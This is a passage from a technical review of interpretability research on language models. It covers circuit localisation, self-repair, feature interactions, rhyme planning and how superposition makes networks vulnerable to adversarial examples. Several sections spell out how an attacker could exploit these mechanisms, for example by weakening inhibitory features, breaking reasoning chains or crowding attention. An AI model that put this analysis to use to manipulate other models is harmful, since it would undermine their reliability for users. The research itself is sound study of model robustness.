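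In relative terms, the separation is strongest for language, where disabling the neurons lowered performance by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on everything else. It is weakest for physical reasoning (16.0% against 4.1%) and social reasoning (7.9% against 2.0%), where the loss within the area was only about four times the loss outside it. GPT-2, which cannot do the reasoning tasks, separates language from the rest but does not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that the finer divisions arise with the ability to reason and don't only reflect vocabulary.

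The results can be partly reconciled. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, so different tasks can depend on different neurons in the same layer, and removing the layer then harms them all. Han and colleagues also chose neurons by comparing pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. A neuron that does the same thing for both problems scores near zero even if it is necessary, so this method tends to leave out neurons that every task uses. The 3.0% overlap between areas is low, but it is about sixty times what chance would give for sets this small. Broad areas are somewhat separate, but removing one narrow skill without affecting its neighbours appears harder, since the neighbours suffered most.

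### Stability across training and scale

A module would be more useful to researchers if it stayed in the same place as the model continued to train. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits for four simple tasks over 300 billion tokens of training, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

Individual heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began working as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Late in training, the main head for continuing sequences (from "Thursday" to "Friday", for example) lost that function just as another head was gaining it. The model's performance stayed steady throughout.

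The procedure for the name task was more stable. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect at each step ran through the expected kinds of heads. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, and they didn't shift dramatically once the circuit had formed. The larger models used the same procedure with small differences. Only the 160-million-parameter circuit has no duplicate token heads. Larger models also used more components for the same task, with correlations between model size and circuit size ranging from 0.6 to 0.9 across the tasks.

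In these models, a circuit's function is more stable than its location. A list of head numbers from one checkpoint could be out of date at the next, even if the algorithm is unchanged. All four tasks are easy enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

General training may also make circuits more complicated than their tasks require. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained a tiny transformer only on a symbolic version of the name task, with six possible names. Two attention heads in one layer solved it perfectly. One raises the scores of both names, and the other raises the correct name and lowers the wrong one. Adhikari suggests that circuits in general-purpose models are larger because the same network has to perform many tasks. This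 is plausible, but the symbolic version also removes the grammar and vocabulary that GPT-2 has to handle, which could also explain the smaller circuit.

### Training for separate circuits

If ordinary training tangles circuits together, a different kind of training might keep them separate. The most thorough attempt is by Gao and colleagues, who trained weight-sparse transformers. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few places.

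Gao and colleagues found that circuits in these sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models that predict text equally well, on 20 tasks that involve choosing between two continuations of Python code. The researchers also counted the connections from a circuit's parts to the rest of the network, which is a fairly direct measure of how separate the circuit is. The main parts of the circuit that closes quotation marks have 41 connections, of which the circuit uses 9. The circuit that counts nested brackets is less isolated. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components left out of the simplified account add another 1,217.

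The bracket circuit was still clear enough to predict a failure from. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and cause the model to close a nested list with too few brackets. The sparse model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability, so at least some of what sparse models learn also applies to ordinary ones.

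Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. For a fixed total number of weights, making a model sparser makes its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. Some concepts are still spread across several nodes, especially in harder tasks. A replication from the Anthropic Fellows Program, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but found evidence that the pruned circuits do not match the models' true computations.

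### Which of the four claims holds

Localisation has the broadest support. Researchers have found small circuits for simple tasks in GPT-2, in the Pythia models, in weight-sparse transformers and, less consistently, in models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. When they call a circuit small, they often count only its attention heads and leave the MLP layers running.

Some attention heads are reused across tasks. The best evidence is for the inhibition and mover heads in GPT-2 Medium, because an intervention confirmed that they interact in the same way in two tasks. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the answer-selection head is probably reused across tasks too, but the line-width head isn't. None of these studies estimated what share of a model's heads are general-purpose in this sense, and the 78% figure should not be used as an estimate because it comes from one pair of similar tasks.

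The evidence that circuits can be combined is the weakest. The unions of string circuits gained abilities that no one could have predicted from their parts, and some lost abilities that their component circuits had. The repair in GPT-2 Medium is stronger evidence because its effects followed from the known roles of the heads, but the researchers had to direct those heads by hand.

Whether part of a model can be removed without harming the model's other abilities depends on the part. Removing circuits of heads and whole layers does harm other abilities in models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. In models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, small sets of neurons can be removed fairly cleanly if the aim is to separate language from reasoning, but not if it is to separate one reasoning task from a similar one. Gao and colleagues showed that their circuits are necessary for their own tasks, but this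 doesn't settle whether the model could still do other tasks without them. For a behaviour such as refusal, backup mechanisms and interference weights (connections that exist only because features overlap) could complicate removal further.

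## How circuits combine to produce an answer

Merging whole circuits gave unpredictable results in the string experiments, but a model's parts work together on every prompt, and researchers have traced how in several cases. Some features contribute to the same output independently. Others have an effect only in combination, or suppress one another. An attacker trying to make the model err needs a different method for each of these arrangements.

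### Measuring an interaction

Two features interact if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Let $\delta(A)$ be the change in the output when a researcher adds or removes a set of features $A$. The interaction between features $i$ and $j$ is

$$I_{ij} = \delta(\{i,j\}) - \delta(\{i\}) - \delta(\{j\})$$

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to attention heads and extends it to larger groups. For example, the interaction among three heads is what remains of their joint effect after subtracting their individual effects and pairwise interactions.

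The simplest example is a neuron that acts as an AND. It adds up its inputs, subtracts 1, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise (a ReLU function). Two features each contribute 0.6. Either one alone gives 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the neuron outputs zero. Together they give 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. The interaction is 0.2 − 0 − 0 = 0.2, which is the neuron's entire output. Without the subtraction, the outputs would be 0.6, 0.6 and 1.2, and the interaction would be zero. To silence the neuron, an attacker only has to remove one of the two features or weaken both to 0.5.

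Testing this neuron one feature at a time can be misleading. When both features are absent, adding either one does nothing, so neither seems to matter. When both are present, removing either one eliminates the whole output, so each seems fully responsible. With an OR, where either feature is enough, adding one to an input that has neither produces the whole output, and removing one from an input that has both does nothing. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves the corresponding result for activation patching. Putting corrupted values into a clean run finds every part of an AND but can miss parts of an OR, while putting clean values into a corrupted run does the reverse. Both methods find every part of a plain sum.

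Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested how well the effect of removing several features together can be predicted by adding up their individual effects. They studied three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on six tasks, including subject-verb agreement and factual recall. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and token position, removed different subsets of them and measured the effect on the output. The sums ranked new subsets by effect almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Including terms for pairs of features raised the correlation to 0.996.

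Interactions mattered much more when Ma and colleagues steered a model with combinations of features on a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions. Individual effects gave a correlation of 0.587, and adding pairs raised it to 0.779. The main test also used features from only one place in the model, so it couldn't detect interactions between features at different layers or positions, which include most of the cases below. Measuring an interaction also doesn't show whether the model learned it or whether it comes from interference.

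### Chains

In a chain, one feature activates another, which then activates a third. For example, one chain in Claude 3.5 Haiku runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin. It joins a second chain, which runs from the word "capital" to features for naming a capital. Lindsey and colleagues found that suppressing Dallas left the capital-naming features largely unchanged, and that suppressing the "capital" features had little effect on Texas. When they suppressed the capital-naming features, the model no longer answered with a capital.

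Besides swapping Texas for California, the researchers tried features for places that are not US states, which also changed the answer, but only at higher strengths. The later part of the chain therefore seems to accept a range of inputs, though it works best with states. The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas, as we would expect if the model had partly memorised the association.

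*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* finds circuits like Claude's for similar questions in Gemma-2 2B, a much smaller model. But not every question of this kind produces such a tidy chain. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) finds that shortcut-like memorisation is widespread in modern models. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) describes cases where a model recalls a later fact at an earlier layer than the fact it supposedly depends on, and attributes this to the surrounding text, which can prompt the later fact directly.

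A chain can fail even when the model knows every fact in it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews research in which models answered both single questions correctly but got the combined question wrong. Often, the model had retrieved the intermediate item (the equivalent of Texas), but its later layers did not use it. An attacker can exploit this by breaking any one link, for example by replacing the intermediate feature or delaying it until after the layers that need it. A shortcut makes the attack harder because the model can still reach the answer without the chain.

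### Adding up evidence

In an attribution graph, the logit of an output token, like the input to a feature, is the sum of its incoming edges. Ameisen and colleagues studied how their 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One path starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and raises the logits of sports in general. The other path starts at the name and raises the logit of "basketball" while lowering that of "football". Ablating the features at the start of either path had a large effect on the answer but a much smaller effect on the other path, so the two run largely in parallel.

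Paths whose effects simply add in logits can raise an answer's probability by much more together than the sum of their separate increases. Suppose an answer has a probability of 1%, and two paths each add 3 to its logit while everything else stays the same. Either path alone raises the probability to about 17%, but both together raise it to about 80%. This joint increase is about 48 percentage points larger than the sum of the separate increases, even though the interaction in logits is zero. Two prompt changes that each look fairly harmless in tests could therefore change the model's answer when combined.

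Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in a similar way. One path computes that the sum is roughly 92, another computes that it ends in 5, and together they support 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. It kept the tens digit but got the last digit wrong, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should produce 92, but the model answered 91, so this account of the circuit is incomplete.

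The path for the last digit needs an AND, because no single feature can detect a particular sum directly from the two numbers. Suppose a feature receives $p(a) + q(b)$ from the numbers $a$ and $b$, and is active when this total exceeds a threshold. To detect sums of 5, it would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But

$$[p(1)+q(4)] + [p(2)+q(3)] = [p(1)+q(3)] + [p(2)+q(4)]$$

Suppose a feature adds a contribution from each number and becomes active when the total exceeds a threshold. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the same four contributions make up both pairs of totals. The model avoids this problem by using intermediate features that each recognise one combination, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

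Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 plus 9 was also active outside arithmetic problems, in astronomical tables and in academic citations where the model predicts the year of publication from the volume number and the year the journal was founded. Replacing it with the feature for 9 plus 9 changed a predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence of a module, since the feature does the same job in different settings and replacing it had the effect we would expect from that job.

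The same feature can also support two competing outputs. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering "9", but they also contribute to calculating 27. Features that represent the type of expression help the model answer "27" instead of "9".

When a model adds the contributions of several paths to produce an answer, an attacker can raise the score of a competing answer or slightly weaken several paths until the total favours something else. Neither method requires disabling any particular path. Both are harder when the right answer starts with a larger lead.

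### Composition of attention heads

Attention heads combine when one head reads what an earlier head wrote. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three kinds of composition, depending on whether the earlier output enters the later head's queries, keys or values. Changing the queries or keys affects where the later head attends, while changing the values affects what it copies. In the name circuit in GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads write a signal that enters the name movers' queries and steers their attention.

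Induction relies on keys. In the "Mr Dursley" example, the induction head's keys come from an earlier head's record of which token preceded each position. The induction head's attention score from position $q$ to position $k$ is then roughly

$$s(q,k) \approx t_q^\top\, W\, t_{k-1}$$

where $t_q$ represents the current token, $t_{k-1}$ the token before position $k$, and $W$ gives high scores to matching tokens. For the second "D", the score is therefore highest at "urs".

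Elhage and colleagues tested this account on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow others would not help. The heads still attended to the right positions. Because the heads don't depend on such knowledge, an attacker who controls the earlier text can choose what they copy by changing what follows a token's first occurrence. Altering the repeated token, for instance by misspelling it, could prevent the match.

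A model with one layer of attention can't build this circuit, and its simpler heads make characteristic mistakes. A head that makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This happens because the head's effect is the product of two factors, and neither depends on all three words. One depends on "keep" and the current word ("in" or "at"), and the other depends on "keep" and the next word ("mind" or "bay"). The mistake is a by-product of how the head works, rather than a useful learned interaction or interference between overlapping features.

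### Inhibition

Features can also reduce one another's activity or lower the logit of an output, as the Michael Jordan features do for "football". Inhibition lets a model have a default response and suppress it when the context makes it inappropriate. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress the "can't answer" features.

One inhibitory feature can also suppress another, which indirectly supports whatever the second was suppressing. Lindsey and colleagues found an example when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages. Features that detect an English quotation suppress other features that make "large" less likely and its equivalents in other languages more likely. This favours the English word, even though the quotation features' direct effect on it is weak and mixed.

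An attacker's text can weaken inhibiting features, which may let the response they were suppressing return. It can also activate those features in the wrong context, which may suppress a response the model should have given. This second attack is easy to overlook because the attacker only adds text that looks relevant, and an attribution graph of the resulting answer would leave out the suppressed features.

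### Attention through pairs of features

Where a head attends depends on features at two positions, and Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, show how to separate their contributions. Write the vector at the query position as $x = \sum_i a_i v_i$ and the vector at the key position as $y = \sum_j b_j v_j$, where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are feature activities and the $v$'s are feature directions. Leaving out bias and error terms, the attention score is

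$$s = x^\top W_{QK}\, y = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \,\big(v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j\big)$$

with $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$. The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in each of the two vectors when the other is fixed. It therefore splits into one term for every pair of a query feature and a key feature. A positive term increases attention to that position and a negative term reduces it. Each term is also exactly an interaction in the sense defined above, because it disappears if either feature is absent.

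The method explains why the model attends to "Sally" in the "Aunt Sally" example. Earlier attribution graphs showed the model copying the name but not why it attended there. The relevant heads attend more to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from the key side of these heads, the model predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally". With "Aunt Mary Sue", two feature pairs contribute separately. One matches "Mary" to the token after "Mary", and the other matches one aunt's name to another.

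Attention can also check whether a statement is true. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow, and found two sets of heads that compare the colour with the fruit. Concordance heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and discordance heads attend to it when the colour doesn't. Pairing yellow with banana raises the attention score in concordance heads and lowers it in discordance heads, while red has the opposite effect. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model first works out a banana's colour and then compares it with the one in the question.

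In the yellow-banana prompt, weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side of these heads moved attention from the concordance heads to the discordance heads and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Changing a "No" into a "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering, possibly because the model answers "Yes" only when several of them signal a match. The same heads also distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, so they appear to serve the same function in arithmetic.

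These scores only partly determine where a head attends, because the positions compete for a fixed total of attention. The weight on position $k$ is $e^{s_k} / \sum_m e^{s_m}$. If one position has a score of 4 and ten others have a score of 0, the first receives about 85% of the attention. With a hundred others, it receives about 35%, even though its own score hasn't changed. An attacker can therefore redirect a head by removing a feature from either side of an important pair, adding a feature that produces a negative term, or adding enough other text to compete for attention. Kamath and colleagues' method reveals negative terms, but they still have to look for the important ones by hand.

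### Planning in verse

The examples so far concern a single next token, but a feature can also affect words that the model writes much later. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* calls this planning only if the model internally represents a later word, and that representation both causes the model to produce the word and shapes the words in between so that the later word fits.

The best evidence of planning comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and another candidate, "habit", were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "a powerful habit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses this result to illustrate the difference between planning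 and improvising. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line. Steering the planned word changed the ending only when the researchers did it at the line break.

In 25 other poems, adding features for a chosen word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. However, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their transcoder missed some of the features, or the model doesn't always plan.

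Results in other models are mixed. Ma and Rui (*Where's the Plan?*, 2026) tested models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. The rhyme could be read from activations at the line break in the largest model of each family, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information. When Ma and Rui replaced its activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme, up to 63% of the new lines took the other rhyme. The other models continued to rely on the last word of the first line. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test, has a feature for words rhyming with "night" that is active at the line break, and that steering there can also change the rhyme.

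In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) found almost no sign of planning at the line break in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When he replaced all the activations there, at every layer, the rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he replaced nothing. He thinks this limits where the Claude result applies but does not refute it.

Models may make short plans more often than long ones. Qwen-3 14B writes "an" instead of "a" when it is about to write "accountant", and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traced this to features for the planned word. Steering could change the model's rhymes about 40% of the time, but the words before the new rhyme fit it no better than the original words did. Planning improved with size in the models tested, so results from small models may underestimate how well larger ones plan.

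If a model plans its rhyme before writing a line, an attacker can change the outcome most easily by changing the planned word before the line starts. The model will then write a line that leads up to the new word. An attacker who changes only the last word has to overcome both the plan and the words already written. If the model doesn't plan, the attacker would do better to change the earlier word that the model uses to choose the rhyme.

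### Self-repair

Damaging one part of a model often causes less harm than expected because other parts make up for some of the loss. Backup heads do this in GPT-2 small's name circuit. When Gong and colleagues removed the circuit's three main name movers and eight known backups together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

Ablating one head at a time can therefore underestimate the importance of the backups as well as the name movers, since removing a backup does little while the name movers still work. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of individual components in an intact model can't always distinguish an inactive backup from an irrelevant part. They instead measure each head's effect twice, with and without the main heads, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows when the main heads are removed. This ranked a known backup above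 another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model.

Patching one component at a time can miss components that work together. Ma and Rui found no measurable effect from replacing any single attention head's output at the line break in Gemma-3-27B. When they replaced the outputs of five heads together, the new rhyme appeared in 46% of lines, about three-quarters of the effect of replacing everything at the line break.

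Some apparent repair may occur without a backup taking over. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that certain components always oppose the main ones, and that ablating the main ones ends this opposition. Suppose a main component adds 5 to the score of the right answer and a second component, responding to the first, subtracts 2. The total is 3. Removing the main component also stops the subtraction, so the score falls to 0 instead of −2. The 2-point difference looks like repair, but the second component adds nothing to the score.

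To test this, Ahmad and colleagues gradually varied the signal from one or two neurons that carry just over half of the effect on true-or-false answers, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. A component that switches on as a backup should stay the same until the signal falls far enough, then change. Most changed steadily instead, following

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\, \lambda$$

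where $E_r$ is the contribution of component $r$ to the right answer and $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). The slope $\gamma_r$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 components. It was negative for 52 of them, which means that they helped more as the main signal weakened. In the name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven had negative slopes.

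Ahmad and colleagues studied one task in detail, and other results suggest that released opposition may not be the full explanation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports the effect of removing ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text in GPT-2 XL. Other components made up for 0.97 logits of the loss, 0.51 of which came from outside the heads known to suppress copying. But those 0.51 logits are the combined contribution of all the remaining heads and MLP layers, which could include components of the kind Ahmad and colleagues describe.

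Because of self-repair, an attacker who can edit a model's internals may need to disable several components to remove one behaviour. An attacker who can change only the prompt avoids this obstacle if the main components and their backups depend on the same information. In GPT-2 small, an extra sentence about Mary caused many more errors, even though all the backup heads were still in place.

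## Interference between features and the attacks it allows

The extra sentence about Mary causes a learned interaction, the suppression of repeated names, to suppress the right answer. Interference is instead a by-product of overlapping features. In principle, it lets an attacker activate a feature with an input that contains nothing the feature represents. The mathematics is simple, and experiments on small networks support it, but nearly all of the evidence comes from toy models and image classifiers. There is little evidence from language models.

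### How one feature disturbs another

As before, write a layer's activation vector as a sum of feature directions, $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, with $a_i$ for the activity of feature $i$, and let each direction $v_i$ have length 1. A later component that reads feature $j$ takes the dot product of $h$ with $v_j$:

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The first term is feature $j$'s own activity, and the sum is interference. Every other active feature contributes its activity multiplied by its overlap with feature $j$, which is the cosine of the angle between their directions. Perpendicular directions have zero overlap, but an $m$-dimensional space can hold only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions.

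Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks small enough to show how the directions arrange themselves. Each network compresses $n$ feature values into $m$ numbers and then tries to recover the original values:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, and the bias $b$ adds a fixed amount to each feature's reading. On any input, a feature either is absent, with a value of 0, or takes a random value between 0 and 1.

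With five features and two dimensions, the arrangement depended on how often the features were absent. When they were usually present, the network stored only the two most important features, at right angles. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

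The ReLU makes these arrangements worthwhile. If all features are equally important and only feature $i$ is active, with a value of 1, the squared error is

$$\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\|v_i\|^2 + b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{ReLU}(v_j^\top v_i + b_j)^2$$

The first term is the error in feature $i$, and the second is the false activity in all the other features. A negative overlap adds no error as long as the bias isn't positive, because the ReLU turns it into zero. A small positive overlap also adds no error if the bias is negative enough to cancel it, but the same bias lowers the feature's reading when it is present. Without the ReLU, every overlap adds to the error, and the network never stores more features than it has dimensions.

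In larger toy networks, the features formed pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this regularity is partly specific to their set-up.

### Five features in two dimensions

In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by 0.309. Directions that are not neighbours are 144° apart and overlap by −0.809. Suppose every bias is −0.35. The network's output for one target feature then depends on which features are active:

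| Active features (each at 1) | Reading before bias | After bias | Output for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| the target alone | 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| one neighbour | 0.309 | −0.041 | 0 |
| both neighbours | 0.618 | 0.268 | 0.268 |
| the target and one non-neighbour | 0.191 | −0.159 | 0 |

The target feature correctly stays inactive when one neighbour is active, but two active neighbours together activate it even though it is absent from the input. The last row shows the opposite error, in which one unrelated feature prevents a target that is present from activating. An attacker could exploit either error.

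Ordinary data rarely causes the false activation. If each feature is present on 10% of inputs, independently of the others, both neighbours are present on 1%. To cause the error, their values must also total more than 0.35/0.309, or about 1.13, which happens for about 38% of such pairs. The error therefore occurs on roughly 0.4% of inputs, which is too rare to outweigh the benefit of storing all five features. This rarity doesn't protect against an attacker, who can choose an input that produces the bad combination.

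Forcing the error in the pentagon takes large changes to two features, but when there are many features, small changes are enough. Suppose a target overlaps with 100 other features, by 0.1 or −0.1 each, and each of those features changes by 0.1. If the changes are random, their contributions mostly cancel, and the target's reading typically moves by about 0.1. But if an attacker raises every feature with a positive overlap and lowers every feature with a negative one, the contributions all add, and the reading moves by 1, as much as if the target were fully active.

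How much does an attacker gain from this? Suppose the list of changes to the features can have a total length of at most $\eta$ (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). If $n$ directions are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the largest possible change in one feature's reading, before the ReLU, is

$$\eta\,\sqrt{\sum_i (v_i^\top v_j)^2} = \eta\,\sqrt{n/m}$$

Without superposition, an attacker could move the target feature's reading by at most $\eta$. In the pentagon, the limit is about $1.58\,\eta$, and an attacker who changes only the other four features can still move the reading by about $1.22\,\eta$. Changing unrelated features can therefore move the reading more than changing the target itself. The squared error grows in proportion to $n/m$, the number of features per dimension.

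### From packing to vulnerability

The argument that interference causes adversarial examples depends on several claims, the first of which is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. This is true at a model's output. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens from a vector of 4,096 numbers. The claim is harder to establish inside the network, because nobody can count the features there without relying on tools such as sparse autoencoders. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are weak evidence because, as Shi and colleagues explain, features with perpendicular directions can also produce such neurons if those directions do not line up with the neurons.

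Even if features outnumber dimensions, their overlaps could be too small to matter, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Some overlaps may also be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them so that interference helps to reconstruct them. An overlap that improves predictions is hard to distinguish from a learned interaction, so the two kinds of interaction are less distinct than the toy models suggest.

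The argument also assumes that the network's protection against interference works on typical inputs but fails in the worst case. A negative bias fits this description, because it cancels interference only up to a fixed amount. But networks can have other defences. In a toy network trained to compute absolute values, some features excited the wrong outputs, and other neurons learned to inhibit those outputs when this happened. Shi and colleagues also review a mathematical construction that adds a correction layer after each step of a computation, so that errors don't build up. Its guarantee covers all but a negligible fraction of inputs with a limited number of active features. An attacker would look for the exceptions or activate more features than the limit allows. The construction also doesn't show that ordinary training produces such layers.

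The attacker must also be able to create the harmful combination by changing the input. This is easiest with images, where an attacker can adjust every pixel slightly. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that the effect can also grow from layer to layer, because false activity in one layer becomes part of the next layer's input. However, an attacker usually can't adjust features one at a time, since one change to the input affects many of them. With text, an attacker also has to replace whole tokens rather than alter them slightly, so the many tiny, coordinated changes that the theory calls for may not be available.

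The last claim, that real attacks work mainly through interference, is the most doubtful. Attacks may instead work because networks rely on patterns that do predict the right answer in the training data but that a tiny change can erase or reverse. Other possible explanations are the way small changes add up in nearly linear networks and the shape of the boundaries between classes. Stevinson and colleagues present interference as an addition to these explanations and note that an attack will exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change.

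### Experiments on toy networks

Elhage and colleagues ran the first test in 2022. They limited each attack to a tenth of the average input's length and varied how often features were absent, which changed how much superposition the network used. Ordinary gradient-based attacks struggled on very sparse inputs because the ReLUs were nearly always at zero and gave no gradient, so the researchers instead calculated the best attack on each feature and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension, as expected from the formula above.

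They were reluctant to conclude much about real networks. Gorton and Lewis tested the idea further on 30 networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions, where features were present on between 10% and 100% of inputs. They used a more conventional attack, which adds a little noise and then takes one step along the gradient. Vulnerability again rose with superposition. When they repeated the older attack, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99.

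The one exception was a dip in vulnerability when the features formed pairs with opposite directions. This is probably because each feature in such a pair overlaps only with its partner, and negatively, so the ReLU removes the interference unless both are present. Risk therefore depends on how the features are arranged as well as on the number of features per dimension.

Changing how often features are present also changes the test data, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should make networks look more robust, because fewer ReLUs are active, so this problem would tend to hide the effect they found.

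### Predicting the best attack

Stevinson and colleagues asked whether the overlaps predict which attack will succeed. In their toy task, the input is a list of evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the largest total. The network compresses the evidence into fewer numbers than there are classes, then computes a score for each class. Because the right answer depends only on simple sums, the researchers could recompute it after every attack. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the right answer.

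Let $W_e$ be the matrix that compresses the input, and let $w_s$ and $w_t$ be the directions from which the network reads the correct class $s$ and the attacker's chosen class $t$. A change $\delta$ to the input raises the score of $t$ relative to that of $s$ by

$$(w_t - w_s)^\top W_e\,\delta$$

For a given length of $\delta$, this is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $W_e^\top(w_t - w_s)$. In the trained networks, the evidence for a class $c$ entered along roughly the same direction $w_c$ from which the network read that class. The best change to that evidence is therefore roughly proportional to

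$$w_c^\top(w_t - w_s)$$

If all the class directions were perpendicular, this would be zero for every class except $s$ and $t$, and an attacker would gain nothing by changing the evidence for the others. When the directions overlap, the best attack also raises or lowers the evidence for unrelated classes. The attack can look like random noise, but the size of each change follows a precise rule that depends on the overlaps.

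A standard gradient-based method found attacks very close to this prediction. Their average cosine similarity to the predicted attacks was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30, compared with about zero for random directions. This is weaker evidence that overlap causes the vulnerability than it looks, because the network is linear and a method that follows the gradient should end up near the best direction whatever the cause.

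The control experiments are better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded, because any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the right answer. When the researchers kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes, accuracy under attack fell steadily. When they forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

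The same theory also offers an explanation for transfer, where an adversarial example made for one network also fools another. Two networks whose internal directions overlap in the same way have the same best attacks, even if one network's directions are all rotated together relative to the other's. Stevinson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing which pieces of evidence tended to appear together in the training data. When the evidence was independent, networks that started from different random weights arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes were linked in pairs, 33% transferred. When the links ran through all the classes in a ring, nearly every network learned the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

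These experiments show that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but, as Stevinson and colleagues say, not that it is necessary.

### What adversarial training does to superposition

Adversarial training is a common defence that trains a network on adversarial examples paired with the right answers. If attacks exploit overlap between features, this training should reduce that overlap. Elhage and colleagues found that it did in their toy networks, but eliminating superposition completely required attacks as large as 80% of the input's length.

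Gorton and Lewis trained their toy networks on an equal mix of ordinary and adversarial inputs. These networks were harder to attack and stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks trained on equally sparse data. In one pair they examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Robust networks also often resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would suggest, which is further evidence that the arrangement of features matters.

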